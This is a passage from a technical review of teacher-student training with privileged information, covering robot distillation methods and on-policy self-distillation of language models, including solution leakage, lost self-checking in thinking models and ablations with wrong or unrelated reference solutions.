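Nguyen and colleagues rewrote their expert by hand. When the teacher is itself a trained network, its training can include a reason to stay easy to copy, as in the method of Warrington and colleagues described in the previous section. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward at every step:

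adjusted reward = task reward − λ × KL(teacher ‖ student).

The constant λ sets how much the teacher should give up to be predictable. Training repeats three stages:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator and receives the adjusted reward. The penalty teaches it to avoid situations where the student would act differently.
2. The program updates the teacher to earn more of this reward. It also moves the teacher's action probabilities directly towards the student's in the situations the teacher visited.
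3. The student learns to match the teacher in a sample of those situations.

Producing camera images for the student at every step would be slow, so the researchers train another network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's observations and use its predictions in the first two stages. The student and teacher also share the last part of their networks, which turns internal features into actions.

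One experiment tests the penalty in a maze with safe squares and lava. The teacher can tell them apart, but they look the same to the student. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each new safe square inside the maze earns another half point. An ordinary teacher went through the maze, and students that copied it failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the maze, giving up the extra points, and its student reached the goal in every test.

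Messikommer and colleagues then tested the method on two harder simulated tasks. In one, a small drone has to avoid four pillars. The teacher knows where the pillars are, but the student has to see them with its camera. In the other, a robot arm has to open a drawer, and the arm can block the student's view of the handle.

| Student's training | Drone success | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
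| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three other methods | 35% | 63% |
| New method, teacher ignores the student | 38% | 61% |
| New method, teacher adapts to the student | 46% | 88% |

Every drone teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, and the drawer teachers always succeeded. The best drawer result is 77% in the paper's text but 88% in its results table.

For the drone, most of the improvement over DAgger came without adapting the teacher to the students. Students reached 38% with an unadapted teacher, probably because they shared part of a network that had learned from the teacher's much larger experience. Adapting the teacher added only 8 points, and some of that gain could be due to chance, since each method had three training runs.

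The flight paths are better evidence that adapting the teacher had an effect. An ordinary teacher is given the positions of the pillars, so it doesn't need to point the camera in any particular direction. After the change, the average angle between the camera and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees and the number of pillars in view rose from 2.6 to 3.5, so the student got information that the earlier flight paths had not provided.

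In the drawer task, the adapted teacher learned to keep the handle visible, for example by lowering part of the arm or reaching from above. It also earned more reward than the ordinary teacher, so a teacher that is easier to copy need not be worse at the task. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that it learned to grip the handle in one attempt because repeated attempts are hard to copy for a student without exact positions.

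### Removing private information from the teacher

The method of Mammadov and colleagues, RAIL, leaves the reward alone and limits what the teacher can use. It works in three steps:

1. The teacher acts in a simulator, which records what the teacher and the student would each observe at the same moment.
2. Two networks called encoders turn these observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists from the same moment match, and makes lists from different moments differ.
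3. Reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes the teacher's list as input. In use, the same policy takes the student's list instead.

A fact that only the teacher observes doesn't help the lists match, so the encoders tend to drop it. In a test called Corners, the player starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher sees which one. After training, the researchers tried to recover the target corner from the teacher's list at the start of a game. They were right 25.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They recovered the player's position, which both sides observe, every time.

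Reinforcement learning must not change the encoders, because the teacher would earn more reward if the encoders passed on the private information again. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed such changes, the student's success rate in Corners dropped from 100% to 28%.

The experiments compared RAIL with other methods in four worlds. TunnelVision is the grid world described earlier, where the student sees only the three squares in front of it. In CollectHealth, a player with a camera collects five boxes whose positions the teacher knows. In QuarterCheetah, the student controls a running robot but sees only the right half of each image. Scores in QuarterCheetah are total rewards, while scores in the other worlds are success rates.

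| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2,187 |
| Its student, trained with DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Penalised teacher (Messikommer and colleagues' method) | 93% | 95% | 93% | 963 |
| Its student | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL teacher | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2,628 |
| Its student | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
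| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

A control experiment supports the view that missing information caused the earlier methods' failures. Mammadov and colleagues repeated the training but gave students the teacher's observations, or the whole image in QuarterCheetah. All the earlier methods then matched the teacher or came close. For instance, the DAgger student's score in QuarterCheetah rose from −484 to 2,100.

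RAIL outperformed reinforcement learning without a teacher only in the two tasks with camera images, because both methods solved the two grid worlds. In QuarterCheetah, the researchers had to train the ordinary teacher and the policy without a teacher more slowly to keep training stable, which may have lowered the scores of both.

The penalty made the teacher perform worse in these worlds, though it hadn't in the drawer task. In QuarterCheetah, the penalised teacher earned less than half as much reward as the ordinary one. Mammadov and colleagues searched for a good value of λ in each world, but Messikommer and colleagues might have tuned their own method better.

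Success rates don't show how many moves a player takes, so they can hide a drop in the performance of RAIL's teacher. In Corners, a teacher that knows the target reaches it in four diagonal moves. A player that doesn't know the target has to visit the corners in turn, which takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, or 16 on average at best. Both count as complete successes because the limit is 60 moves. RAIL's teacher no longer has access to the target, so it has to search like its student.

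### Similar scores and different decisions

Most of these experiments measure only how well the student does the task, and here too, systems with equal scores can make different decisions. The two driving experts both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, although Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately made one brake, turn and choose its speed differently.

A student can also score low while rarely disagreeing with its teacher. In the drone test, each run lasted 1,000 steps. A student that acted exactly like its teacher except for about one fatal mistake every 1,300 steps would succeed in only about 46% of runs, the same rate as Messikommer and colleagues' best students.

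Changing the teacher also changes what a small gap between student and teacher means. In the code-review example, a company could stop its overseer from using the hidden tests and let it see only the clue. The student could then agree with the overseer every time, but it would still make the original overseer's decision in only 80% of cases and would let through faulty changes that the original overseer would have blocked. This matters a great deal if the company wanted the original overseer's decisions. It may not matter for a robot, whose teacher is only a means of getting the job done.

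Song and colleagues come closest to measuring agreement directly, because they report how far the student's predicted motor commands are from the teacher's. But they average the squared differences, so many harmless deviations can produce the same figure as a few serious ones. For driving, a more useful figure would be how often the student and expert both brake or both keep going, counted separately for hazards the student can and can't see. Researchers who use DAgger already collect most of the data this requires.

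## Language models taught by a model that sees the answer

A language model's teacher usually knows the answer, whereas a robot's teacher usually knows a fact about the surroundings, such as how slippery the ground is. A strong enough student could work out everything in a reference solution to a maths problem except its wording. But a teacher that has the solution writes differently, because it doesn't need to search for the answer or check its work. A student may copy that behaviour along with the maths.

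### How on-policy self-distillation works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, wanted to improve a model's maths without the expense of a larger teacher. Their method is the on-policy self-distillation described earlier, or OPSD for short. It needs only problems with worked solutions, and it repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of an answer.
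2. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It receives the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The program then feeds it the student's text instead of letting it write.
3. At each point in that text, teacher and student both give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average forward KL divergence between them, with a cap on how much any one candidate token can add.
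4. The program updates the student to reduce the loss.

Suppose the problem asks for the slope of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, which is 14. The student correctly derives 6x + 2 but then writes 12. At that point, the student might have given 14 a probability of 30%, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives it 95%. The update raises the student's probability of writing 14 and affects the earlier steps much less, because the student and teacher already agree on them.

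The usual alternative is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which can't locate the mistake in an answer. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer, with equal weight, depending on how that answer's score compares with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Within 100 steps, more than half of the GRPO batches in Zhao and colleagues' runs gave no signal for this reason. With GRPO, the model also wrote eight answers per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each, up to 125 times as much text as the one short answer it wrote with OPSD.

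Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested them on three maths competitions. The table shows each model's average accuracy across the competitions.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Behaviour cloning on the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best result in 500 steps | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
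| OPSD after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best result in 100 steps | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

The smallest model clearly improved. For the other two, whether OPSD beats GRPO depends on which OPSD row you compare. The "best" rows use stopping points chosen from the test results, which inflates both methods' scores, and each competition has only 30 problems. These figures support the claim that OPSD roughly matches GRPO with a small fraction of the compute, but not that it produces better large models.

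The choice of loss mattered. On one competition, the smallest model went from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps of forward KL and then slipped to 41.1% by step 100. With reverse KL it ended at 35.0%, lower than it started.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the answer itself. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) attributes most of the gain to the way any worked example in the prompt changes the teacher's writing.

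### When only a stronger model's actions are visible

Some companies sell access to strong models but hide the models' reasoning, so customers can see only what the models do. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, use these visible actions as privileged information. In their method, π-Distill, a single network is both teacher and student. Its prompt includes the stronger model's actions when it acts as the teacher, but contains only the task when it acts as the student.

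The teacher attempts the task, and training then tries to increase two quantities:

- **For the teacher:** the reward it earned, minus β × KL(teacher ‖ student).
- **For the student:** the same reward, weighted by how likely the student was to produce that attempt compared with the teacher, minus the same penalty.

A number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the teacher's quantity, and the rest goes on the student's. The penalty has the same form as the one Messikommer and colleagues used to keep robot teachers easy to copy. Penaloza and colleagues train the teacher as well as the student because models don't automatically make good use of the stronger model's actions in their prompts. In some cases, the untrained teacher did worse with those actions than without them.

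They tested the method on planning trips and on serving customers of an online shop, both of which involve many calls to software tools. The stronger model was DeepSeek V3.1. Its reasoning is in fact visible, so they could also train a comparison model in the usual way, by copying the full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. Customer service for an airline tested whether skills learned in the shop carried over. These are the success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

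| Training | Trips | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3% | 6% |
| Reward only | 28% | 24% | 7% |
| Full reasoning, then reward | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| OPSD combined with reward | 38% | 27% | 14% |
| π-Distill, student's quantity only (α = 0) | 41% | 31% | 12% |
| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 41% | 31% | 7% |
| π-Distill, teacher's quantity only (α = 1) | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 itself | 45% | 51% | 40% |

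On the trip tasks, π-Distill clearly beat training on the full reasoning. On the shop tasks, its lead was about as large as the variation between training runs, and the airline test has only 50 tasks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* claims only, in its conference abstract, that π-Distill matches or outperforms the usual method. The student nearly matched DeepSeek on the trip tasks but stayed far behind it in customer service.

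Penaloza and colleagues compared three kinds of help: the full actions, the names of the tools without the details, and a hint that the model wrote for itself after reading a successful run. With π-Distill, help that made the teacher behave less like the student generally produced a worse student. Too small a difference could also hurt. When they trained only the teacher and gave it only tool names, it learned to ignore the help and soon behaved identically to the student, and the result was worse than learning from reward alone.

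For OPSD, the amount of information mattered more than the distance, and the full actions often worked best. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' version, this version of OPSD also rewards the student for finishing the task, so its results don't show the effect of copying by itself.

### LEAP: advice that leaves out the secret

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduced an earlier method, LEAP, which builds on DAgger. The student attempts a task, and a teacher that sees the hidden facts corrects the reasoning and actions in the failed attempts. To keep these corrections close to what the student could do without the hidden facts, the prompt instructs the teacher to use the facts without revealing them.

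One test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one round, the student looks for a phone by opening every drawer, and the teacher can see that the phone is on a desk. The teacher advises searching desks before drawers because phones are often on desks, rather than telling the student to go to that desk. The student can use this advice in a house it has never seen.

After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished 91.8% of unfamiliar games, up from 65.7%. GPT-4o, its teacher, finished 65.7% when it played without the hidden facts. The student therefore beat GPT-4o playing with the same information, not the informed teacher that corrected it. The Llama model also reached 91.8% when it served as its own informed teacher, so a stronger teacher wasn't essential. On a set of programming tasks, where GPT-4o was already good, a 70-billion-parameter student only roughly matched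 it, scoring 71.8% against GPT-4o's 71.3%.

Choudhury and Sodhi also wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, each allowing it to use more of the hidden information than the last. After one round of training, the most cautious teacher's student finished 73% of games, and the middle version's student finished 91%. The least restrained teacher named the right action but justified it with facts the student couldn't see, and its student finished only 5% of games, down from 65.7% before that round. All five students lacked the same hidden facts, but the teacher's advice relied on those facts to different degrees.

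### Students that cite a solution they never saw

OPSD doesn't tell its teacher to hide anything, and Yang and colleagues found that its students sometimes wrote as if they had the solution too. In one example, a student receives only a question about average prices, with no reference solution. It assumes that there are nine prices because "the reference solution" uses nine values, and later notes that the reference solution contradicts its own calculation. This leakage became more frequent throughout 100 steps of training.

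Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly, then stayed near its starting level. When Yang and colleagues used a larger teacher that saw only what the student saw, the divergence fell steadily.

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports leakage in another model. Each of three forms of help made the teacher better at solving 725 competition problems, but students trained on its feedback referred to "the given solution" when they had only the question.

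Yang and colleagues trace these symptoms to the gradient, the direction in which each training example pushes the student. They split it into two parts. One pushes the student towards the teacher's average over all possible reference solutions. The other depends on the particular solution in the teacher's prompt and averages to zero.

Suppose half of the possible solutions to a problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram. The teacher gives an algebraic opening a probability of 90% if it has seen an algebraic solution and 10% if it has seen one that begins with a diagram. The ideal student gives it 50%. When a standard language model is trained with forward KL, the push on a token's raw score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The push on the ideal student's score for an algebraic opening is therefore +0.4 if the teacher has seen an algebraic solution and -0.4 if it has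 seen one that begins with a diagram.

These pushes cancel on average, but training works on one small batch at a time, and each update changes the student before the next. Early on, the useful part of the gradient is large and accuracy rises. As the student nears the average, the useful part shrinks towards zero, but the 0.4 pushes don't shrink. Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes accumulate and make the student memorise links between problems and their solutions, which they say causes both the leakage and the falling accuracy.

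The argument about the leftover pushes is sound, but memorising may not be the main cause of their results. They trained on 256 problems per step from a set of 123,000. Unless they drew problems repeatedly, the student saw each one at most once in 100 steps. It had seen at most about 5,000 when accuracy peaked, so it had little opportunity to memorise particular pairs.

Averaging alone could also explain the leaked phrases. The teacher has a reference solution in its prompt on every problem, so it is more likely to use a phrase such as "the reference solution", whatever that solution is. The phrase's probability is therefore still raised after averaging, and a student that learned the average perfectly would use the phrase and then have to invent the solution's contents.

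Yang and colleagues tested a prediction of their account by training two more students, one that learned only from the teacher's most likely token and one that learned only about its own most likely token. Leakage grew in both, and it was worst with the teacher's token and mildest with the student's own. This fits the gradient argument, because the teacher's most likely token depends most directly on the solution. It fits the simpler explanation equally well, because a student that learns only about tokens it already rates as likely will rarely pick up a new phrase.

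### Thinking models that stop checking their work

Qwen3 can either answer directly or first "think" by writing a long passage in which it tries approaches, checks steps and backtracks. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off for the student during training and on for the tests, which turned out to matter.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, left it on. They trained five thinking models with full reference solutions in the teacher's prompt and tested the models on the same three competitions, with 16 answers per problem.

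| Model | Before | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, later thinking version | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The last drop is small, but repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern, and every run ended below its starting model.

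Several controls suggest that the teacher's extra information causes the damage. A larger teacher without the solution raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less damage than one that saw the whole solution. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training, the 4-billion-parameter model stayed at 59.0%. Zhao and colleagues likewise found a gain of only 0.2 points for a model of that size after 100 steps.

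Training hurt the models mainly when they were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did worse than the original model, and their answers were much shorter. The teacher also wrote short answers when it had the solution, and they were usually right. The student learned from the teacher to write short answers, but its answers were right less often than the teacher's.

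Kaur and colleagues then looked at individual tokens. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the student wrote "but" to start reconsidering a step. The teacher that saw the answer gave that word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student had, whereas a teacher without the answer supported such words.

After training with the larger informed teacher, the smallest model wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. With the larger uninformed teacher, the rate hardly changed. Across all five OPSD students, words that signal checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while words that signal backtracking or doubt fell by less than 5%.

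They also counted "forks", places where no next token has a probability above 25%, so the text could go several ways. Putting the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the typical share of forks in thinking text from 8.3% to 3.5%. It had almost no effect on text from a model that answers directly, which has fewer forks to begin with.

This resembles the corridor task of Weihs and colleagues, where the teacher never showed the student how to turn back. A language model turns back by writing words like "Wait", which a teacher that has read the solution rarely needs to do. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that using fewer such words causes the lower accuracy. The words are only rough signs of reconsidering, and a model could write fewer of them and still check its work.

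### A falling loss without better answers

In Yang and colleagues' runs, the divergence stopped falling and accuracy got worse. In *Privileged, but Biased* (2026), the loss did go down, but accuracy stayed flat or declined, according to the summary in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026).

According to the summary, this happens because the supplied reference shifts the teacher's probabilities towards itself, and because the loss for each token doesn't depend on whether the student's attempt was right. A student that solves a problem by its own valid method can therefore be pushed as strongly towards the reference as one that gets the problem wrong. It can reduce its loss by writing more like the reference without getting better at maths.

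This kind of pull can also make a model's answers more alike. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* examines a version of OPSD in which the reference is a correct answer that the model wrote itself. The trained model is more accurate on a single try, but extra tries help it less than before. For example, a model that solves the same 60 of 100 problems on every try never gets past 60, while one that solves a different 50 each time solves fewer on the first try but soon has a higher total.

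A teacher's own success is a poor predictor of these effects, as Feng and colleagues' binary-string example showed in theory. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of help for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. How much the help improved the teacher didn't reliably predict how much the student learned, because the teacher could succeed by using leaked answers. Better predictors were how far the help shifted the model's probabilities and whether the shift was concentrated on steps where the student had gone wrong.

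Detailed reference runs often helped in that study, as they did for Penaloza and colleagues, although full solutions harmed Kaur and colleagues' thinking models. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent's tools return information as it works. An agent that copies a look-up from a reference run learns how to get the fact it needs, whereas a student model that copies a confident conclusion to a maths problem gets no outside information to confirm it.

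### Remedies and the failures they address

Most of the evidence for the remedies below comes from the researchers who proposed them, but outside researchers have tested OPSD itself. Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.0 point on five benchmarks of problems that include images, and Kaur and colleagues measured the losses described above.

**Using reward to set the direction of updates.** When OPSD trains the student to copy the teacher on a failed attempt, it can still reinforce parts of that attempt. To address this, Yang and colleagues' RLSD uses reward to set the direction of every update, as GRPO does, and uses the teacher only to adjust the update's size. When the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, RLSD raises that token's probability more if the answer is right and lowers it less if the answer is wrong.

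Suppose the student gives a token in a failed answer a probability of 30%, and the teacher gives it 60%. Training with reverse KL would reward the token by log 2, or about 0.69. RLSD would still penalize it, because the teacher can change the size of a penalty but can't turn it into a reward. The penalty's weight would be 30/60 = 0.5, which a lower limit on the weights raises to 0.8.

| Training | Average accuracy on the five benchmarks |
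|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| OPSD and GRPO added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD also scored higher after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400. But these results come from one model, and the scores have no error margins. The comparison with OPSD is also confounded by differences in setup. OPSD ran at ten times RLSD's learning rate, as in its original version, and its teacher was given full reasoning from a much larger model, while RLSD's teacher was given only the final answer.

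RLSD's gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprising and needs an independent test, because the teacher changes the updates only slightly and only early in training. RLSD keeps each weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and at first averages it with GRPO's uniform weight, so the teacher changes any update by at most 10%. The teacher's share then shrinks to zero by step 50, and RLSD is the same as GRPO for the remaining 150 steps.

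**Making the teacher consistent with reward.** Another way to stop a teacher from endorsing bad steps is to train it on reward too, as π-Distill does when α is above 0. Copying the teacher only on attempts that reached the right answer takes less compute. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites Kim and Lee (2026), who found that this preserved a thinking model's accuracy and shortened its answers. They conclude that OPSD compresses reasoning more than it corrects it, which is still useful for someone who wants answers that take less compute.

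**Using several references.** A single solution pulls the student towards its own wording and method. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over four independently chosen solutions would cut the gradient variance caused by the choice of solution to a quarter. In the example with algebra and diagrams, the typical push on the ideal student would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* recommends studying varied help in future work.

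However, more references wouldn't bring back the habit of checking. Every correct solution reveals the answer, so the averaged teacher would still be unlikely to write "wait". More references also wouldn't remove phrases that refer to a solution, because the teacher can use those phrases with any solution it is given.

**Weighting tokens by disagreement.** In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, about 3% of tokens account for 52% of the total disagreement between teacher and student, so a few tokens can dominate training. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the largest disagreements were about style rather than maths, so they capped how much each token could contribute. Without the cap, the smallest model's accuracy collapsed during training. According to Kaur and colleagues, later versions of OPSD ignore the teacher on words that signal deliberation.

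Giving *more* weight to disagreement would be risky, because the teacher may disagree most strongly with a useful "but". A large disagreement can mean that the student has made a mistake, or only that the teacher has seen the answer. Zhang (2026) argues in *Beyond Absolute Imitation* that training should separate reasoning steps the student could reach from signals that depend on knowing how the solution ends.

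In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) address leakage and lost checking by adjusting the teacher's internal activity. They find one direction in the model's activity that is associated with mentioning a reference and another that is associated with reconsidering a step. While the teacher scores the student's text, they suppress the first direction and strengthen the second. The student learns from these altered scores and needs no such adjustment when it is used. They report better accuracy than ordinary OPSD on competition maths, with leakage and reconsidering both back at the untrained model's levels.

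Penaloza and colleagues had noticed the related problem that words such as "hint" produced very large divergences. Penalising the model for using such words made little difference to its final scores. Removing a student's references to a solution doesn't remove the teacher's other habits, such as skipping a check.

Robert and Qader rank types of help by how much they presuppose the solution, and consider help that presupposes more to be riskier. Kaur and colleagues' results agree with this ranking. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, but it also brought smaller gains on short answers. Kaur and colleagues describe limiting the teacher this way as a partial remedy and offer no method that reliably improves thinking models.

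## Experiments that separate missing information from missing ability

A student may improve under OPSD without learning anything from the hidden solution. A solution in the teacher's prompt also changes how the teacher writes, and in many experiments the teacher thinks whereas the student answers directly. To separate these effects, several groups have replaced the solution with material that can't help with the problem and left the rest of the training unchanged.

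### Training with the wrong solution

In the main experiment of *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, the student works on one problem while the teacher sees a worked solution to a different one. The teacher's prompt states that this example is neither a solution to the student's problem nor a hint. The table shows average accuracy on three maths competitions.

| Size of Qwen3 model | Before training | Right solution | Another problem's solution |
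|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| 4 billion | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| 8 billion | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The two larger models had thinking turned off, so their scores start lower. Each trained result comes from a single run, which makes the differences between the last two columns uncertain. But all three models improved without the right solution.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026) got a similar result in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* with the 8-billion-parameter model, also with thinking off. Training on 10,000 maths problems raised its average on four benchmarks from 35.6% to 59.5% with the right solutions and to 67.6% with solutions to other problems. Training on science questions with the right solutions raised its average on another set of four benchmarks by only about half a point.

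Some replacements did much worse. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, which scored 18.7% before training:

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The same algebra solution every time, with an error that changes its answer | 29.6% |
| The same algebra solution every time, correct | 28.5% |
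| Solutions to various other maths problems | 26.1% |
| A longer version of the algebra solution | 26.0% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| The right final answer only | 15.3% |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |

In this experiment, students improved when the teacher saw a substantial piece of worked mathematics, even if it was incorrect or about a different problem.

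The collapse in the last row is puzzling because if teacher and student have the same weights, prompt and settings, they give every token the same probability, so there should be nothing to learn at first. The collapse suggests that some other difference in the setup, such as the wording of the teacher's prompt, can do serious damage. A worked solution may therefore help in this experiment partly by preventing this damage.

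### Bare answers and short hints

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five models in which teacher and student used the same mode. The student wrote up to 256 or 1,024 tokens per problem. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the teacher sees | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
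| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Another problem's solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The right solution had a small advantage with short attempts and none with long ones. Li and colleagues also gave some teachers wrong answers. On problems with whole-number answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher had correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% when it had two kinds of wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost accuracy whether its teacher had correct or wrong answers.

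Showing the teacher only the final answer worked much better in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026). At 4 and 8 billion parameters, students whose teachers saw only the answer scored within 0.2 points of those whose teachers saw the full solution. At 1.7 billion, they scored 1.8 points lower. When teachers instead saw a hint of about 18 tokens that named only the type of problem, students scored higher than with the full solution, by 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.6 at 8 billion.

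These results may differ because Tian and colleagues used a teacher that thought before answering and a student that answered directly. In that setup, the teacher can change the student's behaviour even if the teacher has no information the student lacks.

### Why much of the gain survives

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) give the clearest estimate of what the right solution adds. They wrote up the answer to each of 5,319 problems in six ways, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning, and compared teachers given each version with a teacher that saw only the problem. The teacher always thought, while the student answered directly during training but was allowed to think in the tests.

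The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 1.8 points with no solution, 2.4 with the full record and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4) is not statistically significant after a correction for comparing six versions. After 50 steps, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 model gained 2 points more with the full record than with no solution.

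Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the content of the solutions matters. When they replaced the polished solutions with equally long solutions to other problems, accuracy fell by 2 points. This left a gain of 1.6 points over the untrained model, about the same gain as with no solution.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three sizes of Qwen3. Average accuracy was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution and 55.4% after training without it, so training without the solution produced about 70% of the gain. When they reversed the modes and had a thinking student copy a teacher that answered directly, accuracy fell to 36.6%.

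A model uses the same weights whether it thinks first or answers directly, so learning to copy a thinking teacher's probabilities can improve its thinking even if it trains only on direct answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the gains were largest on problems that the student, before training, had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when it could think. The student already had much of the ability it needed for those problems.

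To see which part of the teacher's influence the student picks up, Shrestha and Tessier split the difference between teacher and student into two parts. Let T be the teacher's probability for a token when it has the solution, N its probability without the solution, and S the student's probability. Then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

The first part is the effect of the solution, and the second is the effect of everything else, such as the thinking mode. Suppose the student gives the word "wait" a probability of 2%, a thinking teacher without the solution gives it 20%, and the same teacher with the solution gives it 10%. The total difference in log probability is 1.61, of which −0.69 comes from the solution and 2.30 from thinking. The solution makes the teacher less likely to reconsider, but a student that copies this teacher still becomes more likely to write "wait".

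The students' predictions changed in ways that resembled the effect of thinking more than the effect of the solution. But teachers given material from other problems also produced much of both resemblances, so this doesn't prove that the students learned only to think.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much three factors contributed to the initial KL divergence between teacher and student. At 1.7 billion parameters, switching to thinking mode accounted for 55% of the divergence, the headings and instructions around the solution for 15%, and the solution's content for 30%. At 4 billion parameters, the solution's content accounted for 17%. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*) likewise found that adding the solution barely changed a thinking teacher's predictions.

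The averaging proof described earlier helps explain why a student can improve even when its teacher has a wrong solution. The student learns what the teacher does on average over the solutions the teacher might have. Almost any worked solution encourages the teacher to write out a full derivation, so the student can learn that habit whether or not the solution is right. The answer to one problem is of little use on the next. Learning to write out derivations may be how the models improved when both teacher and student had thinking off.

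A student can also learn what is specific to its training problems without getting better at new ones. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt at a programming problem and error messages from its tests. The original evaluation of SDPO reused the training problems with additional tests. When Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on new tests of the problems it had practised but lost 2.5 points on new problems. When trained with GRPO, which learns from reward alone, the same model gained 3.7 points on new problems.

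### Continuing from failed attempts

Hossain and colleagues' recovery test measures how much a solution helps a model while it solves a problem. They took 200 attempts for each condition, cut them off at points from 10% to 90% of their length, and had the untrained model continue them with different material in its prompt. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

| Extra material | Failed attempt, 1.7 billion | Failed attempt, 4 billion | Successful attempt, 1.7 billion | Successful attempt, 4 billion |
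|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution without its answer | 59% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Another problem's solution | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |
| Teacher's prompt with an empty space for the solution | 37% | 41% | 94% | 96% |
| Nothing, using the student's prompt | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |

Some of the solutions without their final answers still revealed the answer elsewhere in the text. When those solutions are excluded, the figures for failed attempts are 51% and 50%. The reasoning alone therefore helped the smaller model but gave the larger one no clear benefit.

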